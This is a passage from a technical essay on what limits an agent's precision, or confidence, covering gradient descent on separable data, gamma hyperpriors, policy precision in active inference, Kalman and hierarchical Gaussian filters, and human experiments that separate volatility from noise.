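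*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linearly separable data, meaning data for which some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up such weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are best. The paper proves that under gradient descent with a small enough fixed step and no regularisation, the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of training time, plus a much smaller remainder. The result holds from any starting point and for any smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail. The growth is slow enough that going from a thousand steps to a million only roughly doubles the weights.

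Noise in the labels can prevent this. If ten identical examples carry nine positive labels and one negative, no weights classify them all correctly, and the best probability is 0.9, which corresponds to log odds of about 2.2. But if the model also receives each example's arrival time, it may be able to distinguish the negative one, and the weights can grow again. A linear classifier with as many independent features as training examples can fit any labels. Label noise therefore limits the weights less reliably in larger models, even when the amount of noise is the same.

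On new data, this extra confidence is partly unwarranted. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the limiting classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as the logarithm of training time. They saw a similar pattern in an image-recognition network, although the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the size of its last layer's weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Its error rate on new images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because it became more confident in the mistakes it still made. Soudry and colleagues argue that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and advise watching the error rate. That advice is reasonable if only the chosen class matters, but not if an agent acts on the probabilities.

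The follow-up work they describe is mostly about the proportions between the weights. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky also covered non-separable data on which the weights still grow without limit. Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues showed that with some adaptive training methods, the limiting proportions can depend on the starting point and the step size.

### Worlds without noise

In all these cases, the agent's estimated precision is higher than its forecasts justify. This need not happen in a deterministic simulation. If an agent observes the simulation's complete state and learns its rules exactly, its errors are zero on new data too, so there is no positive v and no evidential ceiling. If the simulator and the agent differ only in how they round the last digit of a 64-bit number, a temperature near 20 °C will have errors of around 10^(−15) of a degree, which justifies a precision of about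 10^30. If they round identically, the only remaining limit is a design ceiling set by the agent's number format.

An agent that sees only part of the state may still face noise. Small errors can also grow. If the simulated world doubles every error at each step, the agent's precision about the future falls by a factor of four per step, and an estimate accurate to 10^(−10) is accurate only to about 1 after 33 steps.

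Simulators often produce "noise" with a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic program. An agent that can't work out the generator's internal state has to treat the output as random, but an agent with enough computing power might reconstruct the state and predict every number. The larger agent would then have a higher ceiling on precision. The argument from noise therefore needs the strong form of its third premise, that no model could predict the noise from the agent's inputs, not just that no model the agent can run could do so.

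An agent can also predict its own internal variables. If it stores a counter that goes up by one at every step, it can predict the counter with unlimited precision and be perfectly calibrated. But we can't infer from this how precisely it can predict the rest of the world.

In a layered network, a hidden layer's precision can grow without limit even if the network predicts its sensors badly. The free energy that Millidge and colleagues give for such a network has a squared-error term and a logarithmic term for every layer. If a hidden layer's activity always equals the prediction from the layer above, its errors are zero, and raising its precision lowers the free energy without limit. This is possible because the network stores each hidden state as a single best guess. If it also stored a variance for that guess, the variance would count as an expected squared error, and the free energy would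 include a further term that rises as the variance shrinks. That layer's contribution would then have a fixed lower bound, so raising its precision could no longer lower the free energy without limit.

### How much precision a bit can buy

Information theory limits precision in another way. The differential entropy of a Gaussian quantity falls by one bit each time its precision quadruples, and a message of k bits can remove at most k bits of entropy on average. So if precision means the inverse of the mean squared error,

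precision after the message ≤ 4^k × precision before it

Ten bits of information can therefore increase precision by a factor of at most 4^10, or about a million. Intuitively, ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 slots, which narrows the range about a thousandfold, and precision scales with the inverse square of the range's width. An agent that knows a temperature to within one degree could at best use ten bits to learn it to within a thousandth of a degree.

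Real messages usually raise precision by less. Learning only whether the temperature is above or below its expected value takes one bit and raises the precision about 2.75-fold, not fourfold. A noisy sensor also provides less information than the number of bits it outputs. If the agent starts with a precision of 1 and its thermometer has a noise variance of 0.01, one reading raises the precision to 101. The reading provides about 3.3 bits of information about the temperature, even if the thermometer transmits 16 bits.

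More sensors and more bandwidth raise the bound. A thousand such thermometers with independent errors could raise the precision to about 100,000, which takes 8.3 bits. The bound is loose for a single quantity, since 50 bits, about six typed characters, are enough in principle to raise its precision from 1 to 10^30. It becomes tighter when an agent tracks many quantities at once. If the agent spreads ten bits evenly over ten independent quantities, the precision of each can rise only fourfold. The bound applies only to precision that the agent's accuracy supports.

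Neither this bound nor 1/v contains the number of parameters. Likewise, the curves that researchers fit to the loss of large language models include a constant that extra parameters do not reduce. The noise ceiling depends on the world and on the variable that the agent predicts from its inputs. If a thermometer's noise variance is 0.01, the ceiling for the next reading is 100. If the same agent predicts the average of the next hundred readings in a room at constant temperature, the independent errors largely cancel, the noise variance falls to 0.0001, and the ceiling rises to 10,000.

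## Hyperpriors on precision

An agent that sets its precision to n/S, the inverse of its average squared error, can get a badly wrong value when it has made only a few predictions. If the thermometer agent's first prediction happens to match the reading exactly, S is zero and the formula gives an infinite precision. A hyperprior prevents this by making some precisions more probable than others before the agent observes any errors. Most hyperpriors slow the growth of precision without stopping it.

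### The gamma prior

Precision can't be negative, so modellers often use a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers. It has two settings, a shape a and a rate b, and gives a precision Π a probability density proportional to

Π^(a−1) × e^(−bΠ)

The mean is a/b. Raising both settings by the same factor keeps the mean and concentrates the distribution around it.

If the errors are Gaussian, the likelihood of n errors whose squares add up to S is proportional to Π^(n/2) × e^(−ΠS/2). Multiplying this by the prior gives another gamma distribution, with shape a + n/2 and rate b + S/2, so

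expected precision = (a + n/2) ÷ (b + S/2)

The prior works like a memory of 2a earlier errors whose squares add up to 2b. With a = b = 1, the thermometer agent starts as if it had already made two errors of one degree each. The table shows how its expected precision then grows if it never makes an error, and if its errors have a variance of 0.01:

| Errors observed | Expected precision, no error at all | Expected precision, noise variance 0.01 |
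|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 51 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 83.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,001 | 99.98 |

For a fixed number of observations, expected precision can't exceed (a + n/2)/b, however well the agent predicts. But this bound rises with every observation, so it doesn't limit precision permanently. In the noisy case, the hyperprior's influence fades as observations accumulate, and the estimate approaches the evidential ceiling of 100. A stronger hyperprior delays this. With a = b = 1,000, the agent needs a million errors instead of a thousand to reach 83.5.

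Lowering the rate b from 1 to 0.001 multiplies every entry in the noise-free column by 1,000, whether the agent has made ten observations or a million. Perfect predictions are evidence that the precision is very high, but they don't determine how high, so the agent's estimate still depends on its starting assumption.

### Heavy-tailed beliefs

An agent that is unsure of a precision should expect more large errors than one that knows it. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, puts a gamma prior with parameters a and b on a single precision that scales both the agent's prior beliefs and its evidence. Averaging a Gaussian belief over that prior gives a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. With a = b = 1, the probability of an error larger than four degrees is about 6%. If the agent knew the precision was 1, the probability would be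 about 0.006%.

Expected precision therefore overstates how tightly the agent's predictions cluster. The expected precision is a/b, but the inverse variance of the Student-t distribution is (a − 1)/b when a is above 1. After ten perfect predictions, the thermometer agent has an expected precision of 6, while the inverse variance of its next prediction is 5. After a thousand, the figures are 501 and 500, and the tails are almost Gaussian.

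Bogdan also argues that this uncertainty can make it rational to stop gathering evidence. Each new cue informs the agent about the world, but it also moves the agent's belief about its own precision away from the hyperprior, and Bogdan treats the expected size of that move as a penalty. If the hyperprior is broad enough, the penalty outweighs the benefit after a finite number of cues, and precision would then stop rising because the agent had stopped looking. This conclusion depends on the penalty, since an agent that did not penalize learning about its own precision, or that valued it, would not have this reason to stop.

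To test the idea, Bogdan collected 7,875 responses from seven language models and varied how long they reasoned. On questions without a settled answer, such as open-ended dilemmas and forecasts of one-off events, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5). There was no such drop on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The experiment did not measure a hyperprior inside any model, so it supports the prediction about long reasoning better than it supports the proposed explanation.

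### A cap on policy precision

Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, let their agent infer its policy precision, γ, from a gamma prior. They rate a policy by comparing the outcomes it would produce with the outcomes the agent prefers. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The value of a policy is minus this divergence, so it is never above zero. If V is the average value, given the agent's beliefs about its situation and its policies, then

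expected γ = a ÷ (b − V)

Because V is never positive, the denominator is never smaller than b, and expected γ can't exceed a/b. Friston and colleagues set the shape a to 8 and the rate b to 1, which caps expected γ at 8. Expected γ is 4 when V is −1 and 1 when V is −7. They give the upper bound as the shape alone, which equals a/b because their rate is 1. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2014) used the same constants in a second paper titled *The anatomy of choice*.

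Unlike the update for sensory precision, this one never adds to the shape. Each decision starts from the same a and b, so the cap is still 8 after a thousand successes.

The 2013 paper illustrates the update with a simulated game of 16 rounds. The agent holds a low offer that may disappear or turn into a high one, and has to decide when to accept. In one run, expected precision declined gently until the high offer arrived in the eleventh round, then rose to its maximum of eight, according to the paper. But under the printed preferences, a guaranteed high offer has a value of about −0.25, for which the formula yields 6.4. Precision reaches eight only when value is zero, which requires the attainable outcomes to match the preferred distribution exactly. In another run, the low offer disappeared early, and precision fell and stayed low until the last round.

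The programmer sets the cap on γ partly by choosing the rate, and lowering the rate to 0.001 raises the cap to 8,000. The cap also depends on how the programmer scores policies. Adding 0.9 to every policy's value doesn't change the agent's preferences at a given γ, because those depend only on differences between values, but it raises the cap from 8 to 80. Adding 1 removes the cap altogether.

Later active-inference schemes fix the shape at one and use a different update. They score policies by expected free energy, and the expected γ becomes

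expected γ = 1 ÷ (b − g)

Here g is the drop in average expected free energy when the agent revises its beliefs about policies after its observations. Adding a constant to every score no longer changes γ. But if the observations favour policies that already looked good, g is positive and γ rises above 1/b, so it is no longer capped at shape over rate.

A looser cap survives, because a high γ already gives nearly all the probability to the best policy and leaves little for the observations to add. Take two policies that the agent would find equally likely if their scores were equal, and suppose the observations completely rule out the worse one. If x is γ times the difference between their scores, the formula becomes

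γ × b = 1 + x ÷ (1 + e^x)

The last term never exceeds about 0.28, so γ can't settle above about 1.28/b. With more policies, this limit grows roughly as the logarithm of their number, reaching about 5.4/b for a thousand policies and 11.5/b for a million.

This cap also depends on the prior rate, which can change. If the agent carries its updated rate forward as the prior for the next decision, repeated successes can raise γ without limit. If the difference between the scores is fixed, however, γ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of decisions.

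### Dopamine and expected precision

Friston and colleagues propose that the brain signals expected policy precision with dopamine. In their 2014 paper, simulated precision jumps more when a high offer appears than when the agent receives it, and it falls when an offer disappears. Dopamine cell activity similarly rises at cues that predict a reward and falls when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

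In *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014) tested the proposal by scanning the brains of 26 people as they played a similar game, and analysed data from 24 of them. Each game lasted four or eight rounds and opened with an offer of 9 to 15 pence or 29 to 35 pence, which could disappear or rise to 80 pence. The participants practised for an hour beforehand so that they had little left to learn about the odds. The researchers fitted the model to each person's choices, calculated expected precision for each round, and looked for matching activity in the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area, two midbrain regions that contain about 90% of dopamine projection neurons.

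Activity in both regions rose with expected precision. The peak t values were between 4.6 and 4.8, with p values of 0.005 to 0.008 after correction for searching across the midbrain. When the researchers added expected value and the current offer to the analysis, neither had a significant effect. The effect of precision remained significant in the ventral tegmental area (p = 0.035 and 0.039), but not quite in the substantia nigra (p = 0.070).

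These results fit the proposal but don't rule out others. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine. In the model, precision also increases with expected value, so the two are hard to separate. The model explained people's choices only slightly better than one based on expected utility alone (81% of the variance against 78%), although it did better for 21 of the 24 participants.

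Schwartenbeck and colleagues fitted a shape parameter for each person and kept the rate at 1, so the shape was also the cap on that person's precision in the model. The shapes ranged from 6.67 to 34.19 and averaged 18.55, so people do not all share the value of 8 used in the simulations. People with a higher shape tended to wait longer for the high offer (r = 0.45). But the study can't show that human precision stops at these values, because the researchers built the cap into the model before fitting it.

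### Learning precision from a stream of data

Bazargani, Urbas and colleagues (2026), in *Online Generalised Predictive Coding*, built an agent that processes each observation only once and estimates hidden states, model parameters and precisions together. It updates its estimates of hidden states at every observation, but its precisions only once every 64 to 512 observations. The posterior over precision from each update becomes the prior for the next, so the hyperprior changes with experience.

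Their prior is Gaussian over the logarithm of precision, which has a heavier upper tail than a gamma prior. If its standard deviation is σ, n perfect predictions raise the most probable log-precision by nσ²/2, so precision grows exponentially with n instead of linearly. If σ is 0.1, a thousand perfect predictions multiply precision by about 150, and ten thousand multiply it by more than 10^21. Bazargani and colleagues warn that precision can become effectively infinite in flexible models, with state estimates that nearly copy the data, and recommend stronger hyperpriors to limit this risk.

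In the experiments, the agent tracked three simulated populations over 10,000 time steps. The noise had a precision of 400 for the populations' dynamics and 100 for the observations. The agent started with an expected precision of 500 for the dynamics and one of seven values, from 10 to 25,000, for the observations. The initial ratio of expected observation precision to expected dynamics precision therefore ranged from 1/50 to 50.

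Performance was very sensitive to this ratio. In one set of tests, the agent had equations of the right form and represented the populations' position, velocity and acceleration. Its estimates became noisier when the ratio exceeded 1, and at 50 it ignored the dynamics and followed the observations. In another set, it had the wrong equations and no acceleration term. There, higher ratios improved its tracking, because the observations were a better guide than its model.

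Evidence overrides a hyperprior only if the learning algorithm gives that evidence its full weight. When the agent had the right equations, its estimate of observation precision hardly moved from any of the seven starting values, even after 10,000 observations. Bazargani and colleagues explain that revising the hidden states was enough to fit the data. The narrow priors probably contributed too. An agent that expected a precision of 25,000 would have had to lower its log-precision by 5.5, or at least 11 prior standard deviations, to reach 100. It also had at most 156 opportunities to revise its precision, with steps that shrank over time.

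The researchers also tried forgetting rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The rate sets how much of a running total of earlier gradients the agent keeps at each observation. In the algorithm as printed, even a rate of 0.2 gives the latest observation 80% of the weight in a precision update. The researchers chose the rates by searching 1,512 combinations of settings. They report only the best-scoring combinations, with a single run of each, so the separate effect of forgetting is unknown.

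Discounting old errors can in principle turn the temporary bound of a gamma prior into a lasting one. Suppose the thermometer agent, with a = b = 1, multiplies the weight of every past error by 0.99 whenever a new one arrives. The total weight of its errors never exceeds that of 100 undiscounted ones, so its expected precision never exceeds 51, even if it is always right. This is an evidential ceiling if the noise in the world changes so quickly that older errors are uninformative. With constant noise, the ceiling comes from the designer's choice of 0.99, which makes the agent discard useful evidence.

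### What fixes the hyperprior

A gamma prior needs values for a and b. An agent unsure of those values could place a prior over them, but that prior would need its own parameters, and so on without end.

Adding a level can even make expected precision infinite. If the agent gives b a gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 1, this happens before it makes any prediction, because values of b close to zero allow enormous precisions. Perfect predictions make high precisions more probable, which makes a small b more probable, and a small b allows still higher precisions. After two perfect predictions, the agent's weights on the possible precisions add up to infinity, so it can't turn them into probabilities. A single non-zero error would make its expected precision finite.

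At some level, then, the agent must have a setting that it does not infer. In a noisy world the setting matters less as evidence accumulates, because hyperpriors that give some probability to every positive precision eventually lead to the same estimate. It matters more when evidence is scarce or predictions are perfect. The setting could come from several sources, which produce different kinds of ceiling on precision.

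In animals, natural selection could have set the hyperprior. Ancestors whose nervous systems assumed roughly the right amount of noise would have left more descendants, so an inherited hyperprior can carry evidence about their environments. To that extent, the bound it places on precision after a given number of observations is evidential. But selection favours reproduction rather than calibration, and neurons can fire only so fast. A limit that comes from the neurons is a design ceiling in the sense used here, even though nobody designed it, because an artificial agent need not share it.

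Training can set a hyperprior in the same way, but faster. Suppose a manufacturer tests a thousand thermometers, and their precisions average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A gamma prior with a = 16 and b = 4 matches those figures. An agent that starts from this prior and sees ten perfect readings from a new thermometer reaches an expected precision of 5.25. This bound is evidential, provided that the new thermometer comes from the same population, and it rises with further perfect readings. Bazargani and colleagues also used data to choose among hyperpriors, selecting the settings with the lowest accumulated free energy, but they wrote the list of candidates themselves. Training therefore moves the regress back to the designer's choice of candidates and training data.

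A designer can also pick a constant, as Friston and colleagues did with their shape of 8 and rate of 1. A constant that permanently caps precision, as theirs does for policy precision, is a design ceiling. The same two numbers would only slow the growth of sensory precision.

A truncated prior also puts a lasting limit on sensory precision. It assigns zero probability to every precision above some maximum, and by Cromwell's rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the designer cuts off the thermometer agent's gamma prior at 1,000, even a million perfect predictions will only bring its expected precision to just under 1,000. The ceiling is evidential if the maximum reflects a known physical limit, such as thermal noise in the sensor, but it is a design ceiling if the designer chose it only to keep the numbers manageable. With a design ceiling of 1,000, an agent whose errors warrant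 a precision of 10,000 will remain underconfident however much it observes.

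## Volatility and how sure an agent can stay

If a room's temperature is constant, every reading makes the thermometer agent more certain of it. In most rooms the temperature drifts, so the agent also loses precision between readings. In the standard model of a drifting quantity, these gains and losses balance at a finite precision, and further readings do not raise it.

### Where gains and losses balance

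The standard method for tracking a drifting quantity is the Kalman filter. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, describes it with two numbers. The volatility v is the variance of the random step that the hidden state takes between readings, and the stochasticity s is the variance of the noise in each reading. If P is the variance of the agent's belief after the last reading, then

variance before the next reading = P + v

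precision weight = (P + v) ÷ (P + v + s)

variance after the next reading = (1 − precision weight) × (P + v)

Drift adds variance in the first line, and the reading removes some in the third. The two balance when the variance after the next reading is P again. Putting P on the left of the third line and clearing the fraction gives P² + vP − vs = 0, and the positive solution is

P = ( √(v² + 4vs) − v ) ÷ 2

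The steady precision is 1/P. The table shows it for several worlds, together with the precision that remains after the next step of drift.

| Volatility v | Stochasticity s | Precision after a reading | Precision before the next reading | Precision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100.5 | 99.5 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | grows with every reading | grows with every reading | falls towards 0 |
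| 0.01 | 0.01 | 162 | 62 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,099 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1,000,100 | 100 | 0.9999 |

When s is 1 and v is 0.01, the agent gets close to its maximum precision within about twenty readings, and further readings barely increase its precision.

Precision in both columns grows without limit when v is zero, but only the precision after a reading does so as s approaches zero. An agent with a perfect thermometer knows the temperature exactly when it takes a reading, but its precision about the next moment can't exceed 1/v, which is 100 in the last row.

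If v is much smaller than s, the steady precision is close to 1/√(vs). Using a hundred thermometers with independent errors cuts s to a hundredth. That would multiply precision by a hundred in a room at constant temperature, but only by about ten in one whose temperature drifts slowly. Taking readings a hundred times as often has a similar effect, because it cuts the drift between readings to a hundredth, but only while the errors of neighbouring readings stay independent. If taking readings faster makes each one proportionally noisier, vs doesn't change, and neither does the steady precision.

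An agent that tracks many things loses precision on each. Suppose it can take one reading per step and must split them evenly among ten drifting quantities, each with v = 0.01 and s = 1. Each quantity then drifts for ten steps between readings, so the effective v is 0.1, and the precision after a reading drops from 10.5 to 3.7.

All of this assumes that the agent has the right v. If a programmer sets v to zero in a room where it is really 0.01, the agent ends up averaging all its readings equally. After a thousand readings it reports a precision of 1,000, although its estimate is typically off by almost two degrees, which corresponds to a precision of about 0.3. The ceiling therefore limits the precision that the evidence can justify. The agent can still calculate a higher precision, but the excess is overprecision.

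### When the agent has to infer the volatility

In a Kalman filter with fixed v and s, the precisions follow a schedule that the programmer could print out in advance, because the readings affect only the estimate. The Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, whose bottom level supplied the one-step update used throughout, also infers the volatility. In the filter of Mathys and colleagues, each level tracks a quantity that sets the step size of the level below. The second level tracks the logarithm of the volatility, so that the volatility itself is always positive. For readings at regular intervals,

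predicted precision = 1 ÷ ( 1/previous precision + e^(log-volatility) )

The predicted precision can't exceed e^(−log-volatility), however large the previous precision is. This cap is 1 when the log-volatility is 0 and about 22,000 when it is −10. The next reading adds its sensory precision to the predicted precision, so the agent's precision can exceed the cap until the state has had time to drift again.

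The cap moves with experience. After each reading, the filter compares how far the belief moved with how far it expected the belief to move:

volatility error = (new variance + squared change in the estimate) ÷ (previous variance + volatility) − 1

In the drifting room from earlier, an added variance of 0.05 lowers the agent's precision from 5 to 4 between readings. This volatility caps its predicted precision at 20. Because the predicted precision of 4 equals the thermometer's, the agent moves its estimate halfway to each new reading. A reading that matches the prediction exactly gives a volatility error of −0.5. If the agent's belief about the log-volatility has a precision of 2, this error raises the cap from 20 to about 20.5. A reading two degrees off gives a volatility error of 3.5 and lowers the cap to about 16.5. The cap rises when the reading is off by less than 0.71 degrees, the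 standard deviation that the agent expected of its prediction errors, and falls when it is off by more.

A long quiet spell therefore raises the cap a little at a time, and a single surprise can undo the effect of many quiet readings. The equations set no upper limit on the cap, but they do limit how sure the agent can be about the volatility itself. At the top of the hierarchy, the step size is a constant that the modeller sets or fits, and the predicted precision of the top-level belief can't exceed the inverse of that constant. Adding another level only moves the constant to the new top level, much as adding a hyperprior does.

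Filters that add a volatility to the variance before each reading share this kind of cap on precision. One example is the filter Piray and Daw (2020) propose in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, which learns volatility through a second error-correcting rule and includes the ordinary Kalman filter as a special case.

### A boundary that came from an approximation

For years, the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter's update could, under some settings, give a belief about volatility a negative precision. This is impossible, so the program stopped with an error. Mathys, Legrand and colleagues (2026) explain and fix the fault in *Robust Volatility Updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering*.

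The filter approximates the belief about the log-volatility with a bell curve, because Bayes' rule doesn't produce one exactly. It fits a parabola to the logarithm of the belief at the predicted value and calculates the precision from the parabola's curvature. A parabola that opens downwards gives a positive precision. After a large surprise, however, the exact belief can have two peaks with a dip between them, one peak at the old, low volatility and the other at a much higher one. If the predicted value lies in the dip, the parabola opens upwards and the precision is negative.

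The thermometer agent can run into this problem. Suppose it expects 20 °C and the thermometer shows 26. With the numbers used above, the original update changes the precision of its belief about log-volatility from 2 to −0.11. When the repaired update calculates the first precision, it leaves out the term that causes the dip. It also fits a second parabola near the other peak and blends the two. This gives a precision of about 2.5, and the cap on the agent's predicted temperature precision falls from 20 to 2.6, which is a sensible reaction to an error of six degrees.

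In simulations, Mathys and colleagues ran both versions of the filter on the same series of 320 observations under 32,761 combinations of settings. The original finished under 25,331 of them (77%) and the new version under all of them. When they let the volatility change quickly, the original crashed at observation 115, while the new version finished with positive precision throughout. In a separate accuracy test, the average divergence between the approximate belief and the exact one (under the filter's own simplifying assumptions) was 1.34 for the original and 0.023 for the new version, counting only cases where both worked.

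The failures clustered where the assumed volatility was high, but a better formula removed this boundary without changing the generative model. The crashes were therefore not evidence that predictive agents can't represent worlds that change so fast. The boundary was a lower limit on precision, but an upper limit could have the same origin, so researchers should check a limit found in one algorithm against the exact calculation before attributing it to prediction in general. The repaired filter still summarises each belief with a single bell curve, which fits poorly when the belief has two peaks.

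### Telling change from noise

An agent needs to know both v and s to set its precision well, but it observes only their combined effect. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, point out that each makes outcomes more variable, but they call for opposite responses. The agent should give new readings more weight if the world is changing and less weight if the readings are noisy.

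An agent can tell volatility from stochasticity by the order of its readings. Volatility makes successive readings more alike because real changes persist, while stochasticity makes them less alike because noise doesn't carry over to the next reading. For example, one room might have v = 3 and no sensor noise, and another a constant temperature and s = 1.5. The change from one reading to the next has a variance of 3 in both. In the first room, the agent can't use a rise of two degrees to predict the direction of the next change. In the second, a rise of two degrees is followed on average by a fall of one degree. In general, successive changes have a variance of v + 2s and a covariance of −s, so an agent can work out both v and s from a long enough record, but not from a single surprise.

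Piray and Daw built a model that infers volatility and stochasticity together, then held each estimate constant in turn. In both cases, the learning rate moved in the wrong direction. With its estimate of stochasticity held constant, the model treated noise as change and raised its learning rate when the readings became noisier. With its estimate of volatility held constant, it treated change as noise and lowered its learning rate when the world changed faster.

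Blindness also makes an agent's stated precision an unreliable guide to its actual precision. Suppose s is really 1 and v is 0.01 in a room, but an agent assumes s is 0.1 and can't revise that assumption. If it chooses v to match the average squared change between readings, it settles on 1.81. Its stated precision after a reading is then 10.5, the same as if it had the correct values. But it gives each reading a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.095, so it mostly copies the noise, and its actual precision is about 1.1.

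The opposite error can be worse. Suppose an agent's estimate of v is stuck at 0.01 in a room where v and s are both 1. The agent attributes the extra variation to the thermometer, estimates s at about 1.5, and gives each reading a weight of only 0.08. It reports a precision of 8.5 but achieves 0.18, while a correctly informed agent would achieve 1.6. An agent that underestimates volatility can therefore report a high precision because it misses the changes that should have lowered it.

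Piray shows that the source of low precision also affects whether the agent should look again. He considers an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs drift (volatility) and are noisy (stochasticity). For a single option, he proves that the value of information from trying it never falls as volatility rises and never rises as stochasticity increases. Uncertainty from drift is worth reducing because a new observation reveals much more than it would if the option were very noisy.

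Many exploration methods ignore this difference and try whatever they are unsure about. In one of Piray's simulations, four options differed mainly in noise. Over 200 steps, two such methods lost about 100 and 105 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option. An agent that never explored lost 85, and Piray's own rule, which separates the two sources of uncertainty, lost 74. In another simulation, an agent that did not account for stochasticity explored the noisy options 2.6 times as often as one that inferred both sources, even though exploring those options could add least to its precision.

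### What people do

If people limit their confidence in a changing world, their learning rates should reflect it. In a Kalman filter that has settled, the learning rate, or precision weight, equals P/s, the variance of the estimate divided by the variance of the noise. For a given amount of noise, a higher learning rate therefore means lower precision. Researchers can estimate learning rates from people's choices and so measure indirectly how sure people allow themselves to become.

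Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170, the better color switched every 30 or 40 trials and was correct 80% of the time. Half the participants did the phases in reverse order. Participants' learning rates were higher in the changing phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005), and their average rate in each phase was within one standard error of the rate of a Bayesian learner doing the same task.

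The Bayesian learner's precision rose while the chance of blue was stable and collapsed after it changed. After 120 stable trials, the learner was confident that blue had a 75% chance and that this would not change. Fifteen trials after the chance fell to 20%, its belief had two peaks, one for an unchanged rate and one for a new, low rate. After 25 more trials, it was confident about the rate again but still allowed for further change, so it would have reacted faster to the next switch.

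Behrens and colleagues report in their supplement that this learner, with no learning-rate settings fitted to people's choices, predicted 87% of them, slightly more than the 85% and 86% predicted by two conventional models with 18 and 36 fitted settings. In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version in a brain scanner. When they saw each outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the estimated volatility, but the change in their learning rates was only a trend. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, a later paper, estimated a learning rate for every trial and found no significant difference between stable and volatile phases (p = 0.919). The paper suggests that the unequal lengths of the two phases may be partly responsible.

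The 2007 experiments varied only volatility, so they can't show whether people distinguish it from noise, or stochasticity. Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, tested this in two large experiments and found that the two have opposite effects on learning rates, as the theory predicts. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, replicated the finding with 2,532 people recruited online. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movement created the volatility, and wind that blew the bags off course created the stochasticity. Each person played four blocks, one for each combination of high and low volatility and stochasticity, and had to infer both from where the bags landed.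 The learning rate was the change in the bucket's position divided by how far it had missed the last bag.

On average, people moved the bucket further for a given miss when the bird was more erratic (t = 10.7) and less far when the wind was stronger (t = −22.1). By Fang and Piray's criteria, 526 participants responded clearly in the right direction to both sources, 349 behaved like the model blind to stochasticity, and 315 behaved like the model blind to volatility. More than half fitted none of these groups, so many people were only weakly sensitive to one source or the other, which the average does not show.

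A second experiment, with 723 people, used binary outcomes, for which *Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes* had presented the theory. Learning rates again rose with volatility and fell with stochasticity, whether people sought rewards or avoided losses. These learning rates are less direct evidence than the bucket movements, because the researchers had to derive them from a model fitted to each person's choices.

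In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) report conflicting evidence about noise. They had 70 people choose between two shapes with varying wins and losses, in blocks designed so that high volatility with low noise produced roughly the same range of outcomes as low volatility with high noise. Participants raised their learning rates when volatility was high, but noise had no overall effect (p = 0.43). When volatility was low, more noise raised the learning rate, although it should have lowered it. Pulcu and Browning could reproduce this pattern with a Bayesian model that stored volatility and noise only coarsely, at the extreme as just "high" or "low". On their account, people do adapt to noise but often mistake it for change.

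The story given to participants in the bird task described the two sources of variation separately, which may have helped them. A reviewer of *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* sees another possible explanation for the disagreement, based on the paper's evidence that noise affects learning in two ways. People may revise both their estimate of the noise and their assumption about how the world changes.

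Animal experiments that Piray and Daw describe show both responses. Rats first learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone. They then learned about a stronger shock faster if the experimenters had left out the shock on a few trials in between. But animals rewarded after only some signals kept responding longer once the rewards stopped than animals rewarded after every signal. The 2021 model reproduces both results, attributing an abrupt break in a regular pattern to change and steady irregularity to noise.

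### Whether a changing world must bound precision

The human and animal results are about how learners cope with change that an experimenter imposes. A designer who wants a more precise agent can also try to escape the change by giving the agent something stable, letting it control its surroundings, or making it able to track the cause of the change.

Some quantities don't drift. The temperature at noon yesterday will never change, so if the agent later finds a second thermometer's log, the extra evidence permanently increases its precision. An agent can rarely be certain that v is exactly zero, but after n readings, the largest drift it could easily have missed is roughly s/n². A drift that small would cap precision at about n/s, which is the precision n readings provide in a static world. Allowing for undetected drift therefore slows the growth of precision without stopping it.

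Quantities that usually stay still but occasionally jump are harder to classify. Suppose a room's temperature has one chance in a thousand per step of jumping by an amount with a standard deviation of ten degrees. The possibility of a jump adds 0.1 to the variance of every forecast, so the forecast's inverse variance can't exceed 10, however long the temperature has been steady. Yet an agent could predict the temperature with almost no error in the 999 steps out of 1,000 when it doesn't jump. Inverse variance is a poor measure of what the agent knows here because rare, large errors dominate it.

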